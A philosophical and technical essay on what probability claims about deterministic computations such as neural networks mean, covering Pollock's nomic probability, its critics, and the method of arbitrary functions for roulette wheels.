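# Nomic probability and the meaning of probability claims about deterministic computations

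## What a probability claim about a computation could be about

Claims in machine learning often take the form "this network does F with probability p." For example, a network might mislabel a photograph with probability one in a thousand. But an ordinary neural network is a fixed calculation that always gives the same photograph the same label, so it mislabels any given photograph either every time or never. It is therefore unclear what p measures. It could be the share of photographs that the network mislabels or, among the networks that the same training procedure might have produced, the share that make the mistake. It could also be how strongly someone expects a mistake on a particular photograph.

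The puzzle is older than neural networks. Philosophers have long disagreed about what probability statements mean, and mathematicians routinely assign probabilities to questions that calculation alone can settle, such as whether a particular large number is prime. One of the more developed answers is the philosopher John Pollock's theory of nomic probability, which is about proportions among physically possible cases, including cases that never occur.

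### Deterministic computations and neural networks

A deterministic computation is one whose output follows entirely from its program and its input. In long division, for example, the same two numbers lead through the same steps to the same quotient. *CSE525* (Alexandrova and Lei, 2013), a set of notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Anna Karlin, describes a deterministic algorithm as one with fixed behavior on every fixed input. The University of Utah's lecture notes *Recap* add that the input fixes the whole execution in advance, including the intermediate steps.

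Real programs often aren't deterministic. Some read the clock, and some run on several processors whose timing varies slightly from run to run. A chatbot usually picks each next word with the help of a random number generator, which is why the same question can bring different replies. In theory, we can make these programs deterministic by counting the clock readings, processor timing or random numbers as part of the input. A chatbot together with one particular list of random numbers is deterministic. Even then, a person may have the entire program and still have no idea what it will print, because finding out takes more arithmetic than they can do.

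A neural network is a deterministic computation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies this list by a table of weights, applies a simple function to every number in the result, and passes the new list to the next layer, which has its own table. A common function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result of the last multiplication is the output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of exactly this kind, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and writes the network as a function of an input x and weights θ. One network it tests has four hidden layers, each 256 numbers wide, and so has five 256-by-256 tables containing 327,680 weights in total. *The Principles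 of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, states that, given the weights, the outputs are definitely the ones that the function computes.

The weights start out as random numbers. Wu and colleagues draw each one from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the width of the network. The training program then repeatedly draws some sample inputs, computes how bad the network's output is on each one (the loss), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, and nothing random affects what the network computes.

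A toy network with a single weight w multiplies its input x by w and returns the product, or zero if the product is negative. Let F be producing an output greater than 1. If w is 0.5 and x is 3, the output is 1.5, so the network does F. The weight and the input fully determine this result, so it is not obvious what a claim about the probability of F would be about.

### The axioms of probability

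Mathematicians mostly use the rules of probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. No probability is less than zero, and the whole range of possibilities has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities, so a die with probability 1/6 for each face has probability 3/6 of landing on an even number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) also gives a version of these rules for sentences, in which every logical truth has probability 1. The usual extension gives probability 1 to all necessary truths, including those of arithmetic, and probability 0 to their denials. This is a problem for probability claims about computations because, once a program and its input are fully specified, the statement that the program prints 7 is either necessarily true or necessarily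 false, so its probability can only be 1 or 0. The extended rule in effect describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what they know, an idealization called logical omniscience.

The probability axioms don't determine what the numbers mean. Length, area and mass also obey them when the total is scaled to 1, but no one considers them probabilities. Assigning 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one obeys the axioms too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this assignment as an interpretation of probability because probabilities must at least be able to take intermediate values. Yet it seems to be the only assignment available for a single run of a deterministic computation.

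### Frequency, credence and chance

On the finite frequency reading, the probability of a feature within a class is the share of the class's actual members that have it. If a network has labeled 10,000 photographs and gotten 12 wrong, the probability of an error in that class is 0.0012. Anyone can check this number by counting, but it depends on what actually happened. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however well balanced it is, and no coin tossed an odd number of times can have a frequency of exactly 1/2. The number also depends on the class. A man's probability of living to 80 is one figure among men, another among non-smokers and a third among male non-smokers, and a network's error rate may likewise differ between daytime and nighttime photographs.

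A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that has landed but is hidden against the tosser's wrist. Someone who gives heads a probability of 50% is expressing their own ignorance, because the result is already settled. On the traditional betting measure, a person's credence in a claim is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. People's credences often break the probability axioms, but there is a well-known argument that they should not. Suppose a football fan prices a ticket on a win at 0.4, a ticket on a draw at 0.4, and a ticket on "win or draw" at 0.7. An opponent can buy the combined ticket from the fan for 0.7 and sell the fan the other two for 0.8. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so the opponent keeps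 0.1.

Objective chance is a feature of the physical world and does not depend on what anyone believes. For example, a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Some philosophers, including Karl Popper, understand chances as propensities, meaning tendencies of a physical set-up to produce certain results. Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic system can have chances other than 0 and 1. David Lewis held that it cannot, while Barry Loewer allows them if they attach to the system's starting conditions. A computer is a physical object and may well have some chance of a memory fault, but that chance has no bearing on what the program outputs when the hardware runs it correctly.

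### Defeasible reasoning

People often reach conclusions about a computation by reasoning that falls short of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a wall that looks gray. It is reasonable to conclude that the wall is gray, and just as reasonable to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the light is dim and the wall may be white. The premise that the wall looks gray is still true. If the argument were deductively valid, rejecting the conclusion would require rejecting a premise too.

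Pollock calls information that forces such a retreat a defeater, and he distinguishes two kinds. Suppose an engineer tests a network on a thousand photographs, sees no errors, and concludes that it labels photographs of this sort reliably. A run of errors on the next hundred would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the conclusion is false. Learning that all thousand photographs had been in the training data would be an undercutting defeater. The network might still be reliable, but the test would no longer give the engineer much reason to think so.

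A conclusion's probability is separate from how open it is to revision. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in a best guess about a fixed mathematical quantity. The first resembles luck, in that the true value may be somewhat above or below the estimate, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin may give 57 heads. The second is that someone may notice a connection the reasoning overlooked, which can change the estimate completely. The probabilities in these arguments measure only the first, so a sensible person could assign a conclusion probability 1 and later withdraw it.

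### Four places where randomness or ignorance can enter

A probability can get into a claim about a computation at any of these points:

1. Someone draws the input at random. A ticket machine rejects every bent coin and accepts every flat one, and a passenger feeds it a coin picked blindly from a pocketful of both.
2. Someone draws the program, or the weights, at random. A shopper takes a pocket calculator from a bin of a hundred, three of which have the same wiring fault and get the same sums wrong every time.
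3. The algorithm draws its own random bits. A music player on shuffle opens the same playlist with a different song each evening.
4. Nobody draws anything, and someone does not know the answer. The rules of the calendar make March 1, 2100 a Monday, but a person who has not worked it out might give each day of the week one chance in seven.

The probability that the toy network's output is greater than 1 is different in each case. If we fix the weight at 0.5 and draw the input from a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1), the output is greater than 1 only when the input is greater than 2, which has a probability of about 0.02. If we instead fix the input at 3 and draw the weight from the same curve, the weight must be greater than one third, which has a probability of about 0.37. If we fix the weight at 0.5 and the input at 3, but the program tosses a fair coin and returns zero on tails,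 the probability is 0.5. With everything fixed and no coin, the output is 1.5, so a probability between 0 and 1 is useful only to someone who has not done the multiplication. Hardly anyone would be in that position with one weight, but nearly everyone is with 327,680.

If the toy network's weight and input are both drawn from the bell curve, the probability of F is about 0.10, which differs from the figure for either draw alone. Wu and colleagues carefully distinguish such cases. They draw a network's weights at random, but their algorithm then receives those particular weights and estimates the average output over random inputs. Much of deep learning theory averages over the choice of weights instead.

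Quicksort is a standard example in computer science of the difference between a random input and an algorithm with random bits of its own. To sort a list, it picks one item, puts everything smaller on one side and everything larger on the other, and then sorts each side in the same way. Alexandrova and Lei's notes explain that a quicksort that always picks the first item is deterministic even when the list arrives in random order, since all the randomness is in the list. A quicksort that picks its item at random can behave differently on the same list from one run to the next. The difference matters when lists don't arrive in random order, because the first version is always slow on a list that is already sorted, while no particular list is reliably slow for the second.

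The same contrast applies to errors. The University of Waterloo's *Definitions*, a set of lecture notes, distinguishes an algorithm's worst-case error, which is its probability of a wrong answer on the least favorable input, from its distributional error, which is an average over randomly drawn inputs. For example, a deterministic program might always be wrong on 1% of inputs and always right on the rest, while a randomized program has a 1% probability of being wrong on each input. If all inputs are equally likely, both have a distributional error of 1%, so "it errs with probability 0.01" is true of both. But the worst-case error is 100% for the deterministic program and 1% for the randomized one. A user who keeps running one of the bad inputs will get a wrong answer every time from the deterministic program, but with only 1% probability each time from the randomized one.

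Choosing a program at random is similar to running a program that draws its own random bits. The Waterloo notes describe a randomized algorithm, more or less interchangeably, as one that tosses coins while it runs, as one that receives a random string at the start, or as a random choice among deterministic algorithms. These are indistinguishable over a single run, but a difference appears when the program is run again. Freivalds' algorithm tests whether two matrices A and B multiply to give a third, C, without computing the product AB. It multiplies both sides of AB = C by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. If AB is not C, one run misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Each run draws a fresh list, so the probability that twenty runs all miss it is below one in a million. Rerunning a network whose random weights were drawn once, before training, doesn't reduce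 the chance of error this way, because every run on the same photograph returns the same label.

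## A coin tossed once and destroyed: Pollock's nomic probability

Suppose someone tosses a newly minted, evenly balanced coin once, it lands heads, and they then melt it down. Most people would say that the coin was fair, so a toss of it had probability 1/2 of landing heads. But the finite frequency of heads is 1, because its only toss landed heads. Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, uses this case to argue that a probability can't always be the share of actual cases.

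Someone who equates probabilities with frequencies could reply that the coin belongs to a larger class, such as all coins struck from the same die, and that about half the tosses in that class landed heads. This gives a probability close to 1/2, but it makes one coin's fairness depend on other coins. If the mint had struck only this coin, the probability of heads would have been 1, even though the coin would have been physically the same.

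### From actual tosses to possible ones

The obvious repair is to count possible tosses as well as the actual one. Pollock says the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was perhaps the first to suggest a repair of this kind. In 1922 the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed that a probability is a ratio in a "hypothetical infinite population", from which the actual data are a random sample. On this view, the coin's only toss is a sample of one from an infinite population of tosses, half of which land heads. A sample of one can't be half heads, so it is no longer puzzling that the frequency differs from the probability.

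Karl Popper endorsed a similar theory in the 1950s and called the resulting probabilities propensities. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who worked on the logic of statistics, gave the first precise version in 1974, although he did not believe it. He also named such theories "hypothetical frequency theories".

These theories have to specify which possible tosses belong to the population. If every conceivable toss counts, the population includes tosses in which the coin turns into a bird. They also have to explain what "half" means for an infinite population, since no one can count its members and divide. In *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990), Pollock uses the laws of physics to specify the population and a mathematical device called a proportion function to explain what "half" means. Jenann Ismael's *A Modest Proposal About Chance* cites the book as a precursor of work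 by Barry Loewer and David Albert on chance.

### Indefinite and definite probabilities

An indefinite probability relates two properties, such as being a toss of the coin and landing heads, and isn't about any particular toss. A definite probability attaches to a single proposition, such as that yesterday's toss landed heads. The proposition can have any form, and one of Pollock's examples is that no human being is over 130 years old. He writes the indefinite probability of being F given being G as prob(F/G), and the definite probability of a proposition P as PROB(P). In later papers he renamed indefinite probabilities "generic" and definite ones "singular" because he had never liked the term "indefinite".

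In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock (2007) explains the difference with an imaginary make of car, the Xian, whose door locks are defective with probability 0.09. If a mechanic finds that one Xian's lock is broken, the definite probability of a defect in that car is 1, but the indefinite probability for Xians in general is still 0.09. *Joint Probabilities* treats the reliability of a sensor the same way, as a fact about its positive readings in general that doesn't change when someone independently confirms one reading.

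This removes the apparent conflict over the coin. Once someone has seen the toss land heads, the definite probability that it landed heads is 1, while the indefinite probability of heads for tosses of that coin is still 1/2.

People usually need definite probabilities to make decisions. A doctor treating Herman, an adult of Slavic descent, wants to know how probable it is that Herman is lactose intolerant. The rate among Slavs is useful only for inferring that probability. Pollock calls this kind of inference direct inference.

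He also warns against confusing indefinite probabilities with the probability distributions in mathematics textbooks. A random variable is a function that assigns a value to each member of a population, such as each person's height. Its distribution is a collection of probabilities, one for each value or range of values, whereas prob(F/G) is a single number.

### Physically possible objects

"Nomic" comes from the Greek word for law. In *The theory of nomic probability*, Pollock (1992) describes nomic probability as the kind that appears in statistical laws of nature. He does not think it is the only sensible kind of indefinite probability, but he considers it the central one and can define several others in terms of it.

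Pollock starts with laws that have no exceptions. The law that all electrons are negatively charged covers more than the electrons that actually exist. If a laboratory cancels an experiment that would have produced a few more, the law still implies that those electrons would have been negatively charged. Pollock therefore reads it as a statement about every physically possible electron. He reads statistical laws the same way, except that they give a proportion. His example is a law on which a hadron, a particle made of quarks, has probability 0.5 of being negatively charged. This means that half of all physically possible hadrons would be negatively charged, whatever the share among actual hadrons.

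The nomic probability prob(F/G) is the proportion of physically possible Gs that are Fs. A physically possible G is an ordered pair (w, x), where w is a possible world (a complete way things could have been) compatible with all the physical laws, and x is an object that has the property G in w.

Pollock uses pairs because the same object can be a G in one world and not in another. Let G be the property of being a tossed coin. In world w₁ the owner tosses our coin and it lands heads, in w₂ the owner tosses it and it lands tails, and in w₃ the owner spends it on a newspaper. If the set contained coins instead of pairs, we couldn't say whether this coin belonged among the tossed ones, or among those that land heads. With pairs, (w₁, coin) counts as a tossed coin that lands heads, (w₂, coin) as a tossed coin that lands tails, and (w₃, coin) as a coin that isn't tossed. One coin with one actual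 toss can therefore provide any number of possible cases.

Pollock assumes that if the laws allow any Gs, infinitely many worlds contain some, so the sets of pairs are always infinite. He also treats two properties as identical if they have the same physically possible instances. For example, being an electron and being a negatively charged electron are the same property, because the laws rule out any other kind of electron.

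### The axioms for proportions

The proportion function ρ(X, Y) gives the share of set Y that lies in set X. If Y is finite and not empty, this is the number of members Y has in common with X, divided by the number of members of Y. For infinite sets, Pollock assumes that ρ still obeys the usual axioms of conditional probability. Below, A ∩ B is the overlap of sets A and B, and A ∪ B is the two combined.

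- A proportion is never less than 0 or greater than 1.
- If every member of B is also in A, then ρ(A, B) = 1.
- If C has at least one member, and no member of C is in both A and B, then ρ(A ∪ B, C) = ρ(A, C) + ρ(B, C).
- If C has at least one member, then ρ(A ∩ B, C) = ρ(A, C) · ρ(B, A ∩ C).

A deck of cards illustrates the last axiom. Queens make up 4/52 of the deck and half the queens are red, so red queens make up 4/52 × 1/2 = 2/52. The conditions that C is not empty prevent a contradiction. Every set contains the empty set, ∅, so the second axiom gives ρ(X, ∅) = 1 for every X, and adding two such shares would give 2.

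Pollock adds three principles about subsets, relations and pairs. The standard axioms don't cover them, but for finite sets all three are theorems of elementary set theory.

The finite-set principle equates a share among subsets of a fixed size N with a share among ordered lists of N different members. In the set {a, b, c} with N = 2, for example, two of the three two-member subsets contain a. Four of the six ordered lists of two different members also contain a, so the share is 2/3 either way.

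The projection principle is about averages. If paperbacks make up between 60% and 70% of the books on each shelf in a shop, their share of the books on all the shelves together is in the same range. In Pollock's notation, F stands for being a paperback, G for being a shelf in the shop, and R for the relation between a book and its shelf. If ρ(Fx / Rxy) lies between p and q for every y that is G, then among all pairs x, y with Rxy and Gy, the share in which x is F also lies between p and q.

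The crossproduct principle concerns pairs made from two different sets. C × D is the set of all ordered pairs with a first member from C and a second member from D. If neither C nor D is empty, then

ρ(A × B, C × D) = ρ(A, C) · ρ(B, D).

Suppose C is a set of three shirts, two of them blue, and D is a set of four hats, one of them black. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a shirt with a hat, and 2 × 1 = 2 of these pair a blue shirt with the black hat. The share of such pairs is 2/12, or 1/6. Multiplying the separate shares gives the same result, since 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

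Pollock says he often hears the objection that this principle tacitly assumes statistical independence, because the probabilities of two events can normally be multiplied only when neither event makes the other more or less likely. He replies that the principle is about proportions, not probabilities. Even if the owner of the shirts wears the black hat only with a blue shirt, so that hat color and shirt color are strongly connected in the outfits worn, the 12 pairs include every combination, worn or not. Two of them are still blue with black, so the calculation doesn't depend on independence.

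For finite sets this reply is clearly right. For infinite sets, counting can't give the proportions, so the principle becomes a postulate. A mathematician could define a measure on infinite sets of pairs that gives some combinations more weight than others, and the crossproduct principle rules such measures out. Pollock considers his assumption conservative because it only extends to infinite sets what is true of all finite ones. That makes it a natural choice, but a critic could still call it a decision about what "proportion" will mean for infinite sets.

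The principle is important because Pollock uses it to connect infinite sets with finite samples. Suppose that the share of As in an infinite set B is p. Among ordered triples of different members of B, the share in which the first two are As and the third is not is p × p × (1 − p). Two As and one non-A can come in three orders, so by the finite-set principle the share of three-member subsets with exactly two As is 3p²(1 − p). If p is 1/2, this is 3/8. For subsets with N members, the share with exactly k As is

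N! / (k! (N − k)!) · pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

When p is 1/2, about 96% of subsets with 100 members have between 40 and 60 As, and in larger subsets the proportion of As is usually even closer to one half. Pollock calls this the law of large numbers for proportions. If half of all physically possible tosses land heads, nearly all large finite collections of them are about half heads, although a collection of one toss is either all heads or all tails.

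### Why Pollock rejects countable additivity

The addition axiom above covers two sets that don't overlap, and repeating it covers any finite number of them. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite list of such sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this extension as controversial and notes that Kolmogorov adopted it arbitrarily.

Pollock rejects countable additivity for nomic probability. He mentions a counterexample of his own, from a 2006 book, that he finds compelling, and lists other critics and doubters, including Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage and Kyburg. The University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox*, a set of course notes, explains the difficulty with a fair lottery that has infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If each ticket has the same probability above zero, the probabilities add up to infinity. If each has probability zero, they add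 up to zero. The total should be 1, so neither assignment works. De Finetti's solution is to give each ticket probability zero and drop countable additivity, which makes it illegitimate to add up the infinite list.

Ordinary talk about proportions leads to the same conclusion. It seems right that half of all whole numbers are even, and that the number 7 makes up a zero share of them. Every other number also has a share of zero, yet together the numbers make up the entire set, whose share is 1.

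Rejecting countable additivity makes some of Pollock's results more awkward to state. For any margin greater than zero, he can prove that certain unknown probabilities have a probability of 1 of lying within that margin of a given value. But to conclude that they equal the value exactly, with probability 1, he would have to combine infinitely many of these results, which requires countable additivity.

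### Whether the account is circular

The axioms do not determine which function ρ is. The even numbers again show why. If we list the whole numbers in their usual order, the share of even numbers in the list so far approaches 1/2. If we instead keep listing two odd numbers and then one even number (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on), every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share approaches 1/3. The possible tosses of a coin are also infinite in number, and they have no natural order.

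Pollock concedes that we probably cannot pick out the right proportion function without appealing to prob itself. He postulates only that some proportion function matches prob. This looks circular, because "probability 1/2" means that half of the physically possible tosses land heads, and "half" here means whatever share makes the probability 1/2.

Pollock uses ρ only to work out the formal properties of prob, that is, which probabilities follow from which others. The circle would be vicious if he used ρ to define prob or to find its values. The values come from statistical induction, in which a researcher observes the share of As in a sample of Bs and concludes that prob(A/B) is approximately the same. If 1,000 tosses of coins like the destroyed one include 507 heads, it is reasonable to put the probability of heads for such coins at about 0.5. Pollock stresses that we need a starting point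 like this, which doesn't require already knowing any such probabilities. Since he can define ρ and prob in terms of each other, the same 1,000 tosses are also evidence about ρ.

Pollock holds that prob gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. He describes this role in four parts: how we find probabilities by induction, how we calculate some from others, when a high probability justifies a belief, and how we reach definite probabilities. In *Sketch of the Theory of Nomic Probability*, Pollock (1987) proposes to use an account of justified belief to explain probability, which reverses a common strategy in philosophy. He denies that probability can explain what makes beliefs justified.

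Pollock accordingly says that we need not treat the possible worlds and possible objects as things that exist. He is also cautious about intuitions about infinite proportions. In the 1990 book he examines stronger axioms for ρ and finds that many are plausible individually but contradict one another. He is more confident of certain principles about prob than of the stronger axioms from which he can derive them, so he regards the derivations as explanations of those principles, not proofs.

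This seems to me a good answer to the charge of circularity as far as knowledge is concerned, since no one has to know ρ before estimating a probability.

 Whether it also settles what a probability is remains disputed.

The philosopher Ellery Eells set a stricter standard for theories of objective probability. He asked that they explain probability entirely in terms people can understand without already having the idea of physical probability. The standard has merit, because describing probability only as "some function that obeys the probability axioms" doesn't distinguish it from length or mass. Pollock's theory does not meet the standard, since he identifies ρ only through prob.

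The best reply on Pollock's behalf is that the standard is too strict. We can explain many concepts only by describing when to apply them and what follows when we do. A person who knows how to estimate a probability from a sample, calculate with it and use it to form beliefs can easily tell it apart from mass. But the reply is least convincing for a coin when no one ever makes another like it. Suppose two people disagree about whether such a coin's probability of heads was 0.5 or 0.6. The only sample is a single toss, which barely helps to settle this. There is supposed to be a correct answer, given by ρ, but nobody has specified ρ independently. They could appeal to the coin's even weight, but they would then need a further reason to think that even weight makes heads and tails equally probable.

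### Fitelson's criticisms

The philosopher Branden Fitelson doubts that there is a true proportion function over the worlds the laws allow, or that we could know it if there were. Pollock's appeal to induction addresses the second doubt but does less to answer the first. However, someone who follows Pollock in not taking the possible worlds seriously needs only the rules for reasoning with prob, not a real population of worlds to measure.

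Fitelson also found a gap in a list of probability axioms in Pollock's 2006 book. The list does not rule out negative probabilities, so a statement could have probability 2 and its denial probability −1. Adding the missing axiom fixes this, and the axioms for ρ already keep every proportion between 0 and 1.

A more interesting criticism is that Pollock's account of the role of probability in reasoning relies on an unexplained term. He holds that if c is a G and prob(F/G) is greater than 0.5, we have a defeasible reason to believe that c is an F, and a higher probability makes the reason stronger. He calls this rule the statistical syllogism and thinks people rely on it when they believe what they read in a newspaper, because they know that reports of that kind are usually true. The rule applies only if F is "projectible" with respect to G, which roughly means that F is the sort of property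 we can generalize about from samples. Pollock admits that no one has a good analysis of projectibility.

Fitelson's example is a 35-year-old man who tests positive for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 men of his age. The test gives the wrong result once in 1,000 times, whether or not the person has the disease. Because the disease is rare, most positive results are false alarms, and the probability that the man is healthy is still about 0.91. By the statistical syllogism, a positive result is a strong reason to believe that he does not have the disease. Fitelson finds this counterintuitive, because the result has lowered the probability that he is healthy from 0.9999 to 0.91.

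Pollock's rules for defeaters provide a partial reply. Before the test, the man's age gave his doctor a very strong reason to think him healthy. Pollock holds that more specific information undercuts such an inference if it lowers the probability, although the new probability may still support a weaker inference to the same conclusion. The positive result therefore defeats the reason based on 0.9999 and leaves a weaker one based on 0.91. This correctly describes how the test weakens the case for the man's health. But because the statistical syllogism depends only on how high a probability is, and not on whether the evidence raised or lowered it, the positive test itself still counts as a reason to think him healthy, which is odd.

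### Norton's doubts about possibility

Pollock's definition also depends on the idea of a physically possible world. Norton (2022), in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, argues that the only defensible kinds of possibility are logical and empirical. Something is empirically possible if the evidence gives it at least some positive support. It isn't enough that nothing we know rules it out, he says, because then we would have to accept the possibility of levitating wizards in other universes.

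Norton sees scientific laws as ordinary truths about the world with a very broad scope. He argues that no known law is universal, since general relativity fails at very small scales and quantum theory fails where gravity is very strong. He interprets a theory's claims about what is possible as a large collection of statements about evidence, of the form "if this happens, there is some evidence for that". He compares a theory to a restaurant menu. Anyone who orders a Reuben sandwich will get one, but the kitchen doesn't need to have every dish already cooked.

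Norton's argument applies to nomic probability, although he does not direct it at Pollock. If he is right, there is no existing stock of possible tosses for ρ to measure. He interprets physical chances as degrees of support, so "a toss of this coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads" would mean that the fact that someone tosses the coin supports heads to degree 1/2.

Pollock can easily answer the point about the limits of known laws, because his definition refers to the true physical laws, whatever they are, and not to our current theories. This makes it hard to say exactly which worlds are physically possible, but we don't need to know that to estimate a probability from a sample. On the stock of possible tosses, he can again say that possible worlds are a convenient way to state the mathematics. That concession brings the two philosophers fairly close, because both then explain claims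 about possible cases by their role in inference.

Norton and Pollock still differ over how widely numerical probabilities apply. Norton holds that the background facts sometimes don't justify using probabilities, and that other kinds of inductive reasoning are more appropriate in those cases. Pollock's axioms have no such exception, and he writes as though there is a proportion for any two properties. This difference matters little for coins, which people have tossed many times, but it matters more for a property that no one has sampled and no theory covers. Norton's reluctance to assume that there is a number seems reasonable in that case.

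### Nomic probability and fixed computations

For the toy network from the previous section, let G be the property of being a correct run with weight 0.5 and input 3, and let F again be producing an output greater than 1. The output is 1.5 in every physically possible world, because arithmetic doesn't vary from world to world. So every physically possible G is an F, and prob(F/G) is 1 by the second axiom. Replacing actual cases with possible ones doesn't give an intermediate probability here, although it did for the coin.

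We can get a probability between 0 and 1 by describing the run less specifically. If G leaves the input open, some physically possible runs produce an output greater than 1 and others don't. If G also specifies that someone draws the input from a standard bell curve, the probability of such an output is 0.02. Otherwise, the probability is a proportion across every way a physically possible world could supply the network with an input, and no one knows what that proportion is.

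The table compares nomic probability with finite frequency and credence.

| | Finite frequency | Credence | Nomic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The share of actual cases | How strongly a person believes something | The share of physically possible cases |
| Heads, for the coin that landed heads once | 1 | Typically 1/2 before the person sees the result, and 1 afterward | 1/2 |
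| How to find it | Count the cases | See which bets the person would accept | Generalize from a sample |
| An output greater than 1, for weight 0.5 and input 3 | 1, if the network has run | Possibly any value until the person does the multiplication | 1 |

The coin's probability of 1/2 also depends on how much detail G includes. "A toss of this coin" leaves out how fast the coin spins and how far it falls. If the laws of motion are deterministic and G includes all such details, every physically possible toss of that exact kind lands the same way, so the probability of heads is 0 or 1.

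## A roulette wheel under deterministic laws: probability from spread-out starting conditions

A roulette wheel raises the same problem as a coin toss described in full detail. If the laws of motion are deterministic, the speed of the croupier's spin and the friction on the wheel determine the pocket where it stops. Yet a wheel with equal numbers of red and black pockets lands on red about half the time. Widening the red pockets would raise that share, whether or not any gambler knew about it. So the probability of red seems to be a fact about the wheel, even though each spin has only one possible result.

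The best-known attempt to explain this is the method of arbitrary functions. The physiologist Johannes von Kries sketched the idea in 1886, the mathematician Henri Poincaré worked out the details a decade later, and Eberhard Hopf developed them further in the 1930s. They noticed that a tiny change in the speed of a spin can change the color, so almost any reasonable spread of speeds contains red-producing and black-producing speeds in nearly equal amounts. The "arbitrary function" is the curve that describes the spread.

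### From speeds to colors

Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* describes a simplified wheel with 36 pockets, each 10 degrees wide and alternately black and red. The pointer starts at the edge of a black pocket, and friction slows the wheel at a constant rate d. A wheel with starting speed v stops after v/d seconds, having turned v²/(2d) degrees. Black wins if this total is between 0 and 10 degrees, red wins if it is between 10 and 20, and so on.

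Suppose the wheel slows by 10 degrees per second every second. If it starts at 400 degrees per second, it turns through 400²/20 = 8,000 degrees, just over 22 turns, and stops on black. If it starts at 400.3 degrees per second, it turns 12 degrees further and stops on red. Near this speed, each band of starting speeds that produces a single color is only about 0.25 degrees per second wide. To choose the color, the croupier would have to control the starting speed to within one part in a thousand.

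In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Michael Strevens calls the share of speeds within any small range that produce red the "strike ratio" for red. It is 1/2 for this wheel, and it would be 1/3 if only a third of the pockets were red. The strike ratio depends only on how the wheel works, but the probability of red does not always equal it.

### How far the probability can be from one half

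Suppose the starting speeds that lead to red and black alternate in bands, each of width δ. Let f be the probability density of the starting speed, so the area under f over any range of speeds is the probability that the starting speed falls in that range. The total variation V of f is the sum of the sizes of all its rises and falls. For example, a curve that climbs from 0 to 0.2 and then drops back to 0 has a total variation of 0.4.

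We can pair each red band with the black band just above it, so that every red speed v has a black partner v + δ. The probability of red minus the probability of black is then the total of f(v) − f(v + δ) over all the red speeds. To see how large this can be, take one speed from each red band, always at the same position within the band. The steps from these speeds to their partners don't overlap, so the changes in f across them add up to at most V. This is true for every position in the band, and the band has width δ, so the two probabilities differ by at most δV. Since they add up to 1, each is at most half that distance from one half:

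|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ δV/2.

Suppose the speeds range from 20 to 30 and their density is a triangle with its peak at 25. The triangle's area must be 1, so its height is 0.2 and V is 0.4. If the bands have width 0.05, the probability of red is within 0.05 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.01 of one half. This bound is a worst case, and here the probability is exactly one half. If the first band is red, each black band is slightly more probable than the red band before it while the density rises, and less probable by the same amount while it falls, so the differences cancel.

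On a real wheel the bands of speed get narrower as the speed increases. Poincaré (1912), in *Calcul des probabilités*, avoids this by using the total angle that the wheel turns, since each pocket takes up the same angle. He assumes that the probability density of this angle is never steeper than some number M and that the wheel never turns further than an angle A. He shows that if each pocket has width ε, the probabilities of red and black differ by at most MAε.

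Both versions need the density to be fairly smooth. Suppose a croupier with superhuman control always spins at a speed between 20 and 30 that leads to red, and uses all such speeds equally often. The density then jumps between 0 and 0.2 at the edge of every band. There are 100 red bands in this range, so V is 40, and the bound only places the probability within 1 of one half, which is true of any probability. Poincaré acknowledges that he could not calculate anything if he knew nothing about the density.

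One way to weaken the assumption is to take a limit. Poincaré lets the number of pockets grow without bound, and Hopf lets the friction shrink to zero. In either limit, the probability of red approaches one half for any distribution that has a density, even the superhuman croupier's. Strevens replies that human croupiers don't spin wheels infinitely fast, and that only the wheel's behavior at the speeds they actually use matters. Gallow adds that the equations of motion would fail long before the limit, because a wheel spinning near the speed of light would vaporize in a thermonuclear reaction. The bound δV/2 is more useful in practice because it applies to a real wheel at ordinary speeds.

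### What the spread of speeds represents

The calculation derives a probability of red from a probability distribution over speeds, but it doesn't explain what that distribution means. If the distribution describes physical chances in the croupier's arm, and the arm is deterministic too, we still have to explain what chances mean in a deterministic system.

Strevens says that in nearly all long series of actual spins, a graph of how often each speed occurs is smooth on the scale of the color bands. When it is, and the strike ratio for red (the proportion of speeds that produce red) is the same in every small range of speeds, he defines the probability of red as that ratio. This definition relies on the frequencies of actual speeds, so it doesn't require a probability distribution over them.

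But frequencies can be accidents, as with the coin that landed heads on its only toss. Strevens therefore also requires the smoothness to be robust, meaning that the speeds would very probably still have been smoothly distributed if people had spun the wheel at other times or used slightly different wheels. He thinks this holds for coins because people's muscles vary too much to favor one narrow band of speeds over the next.

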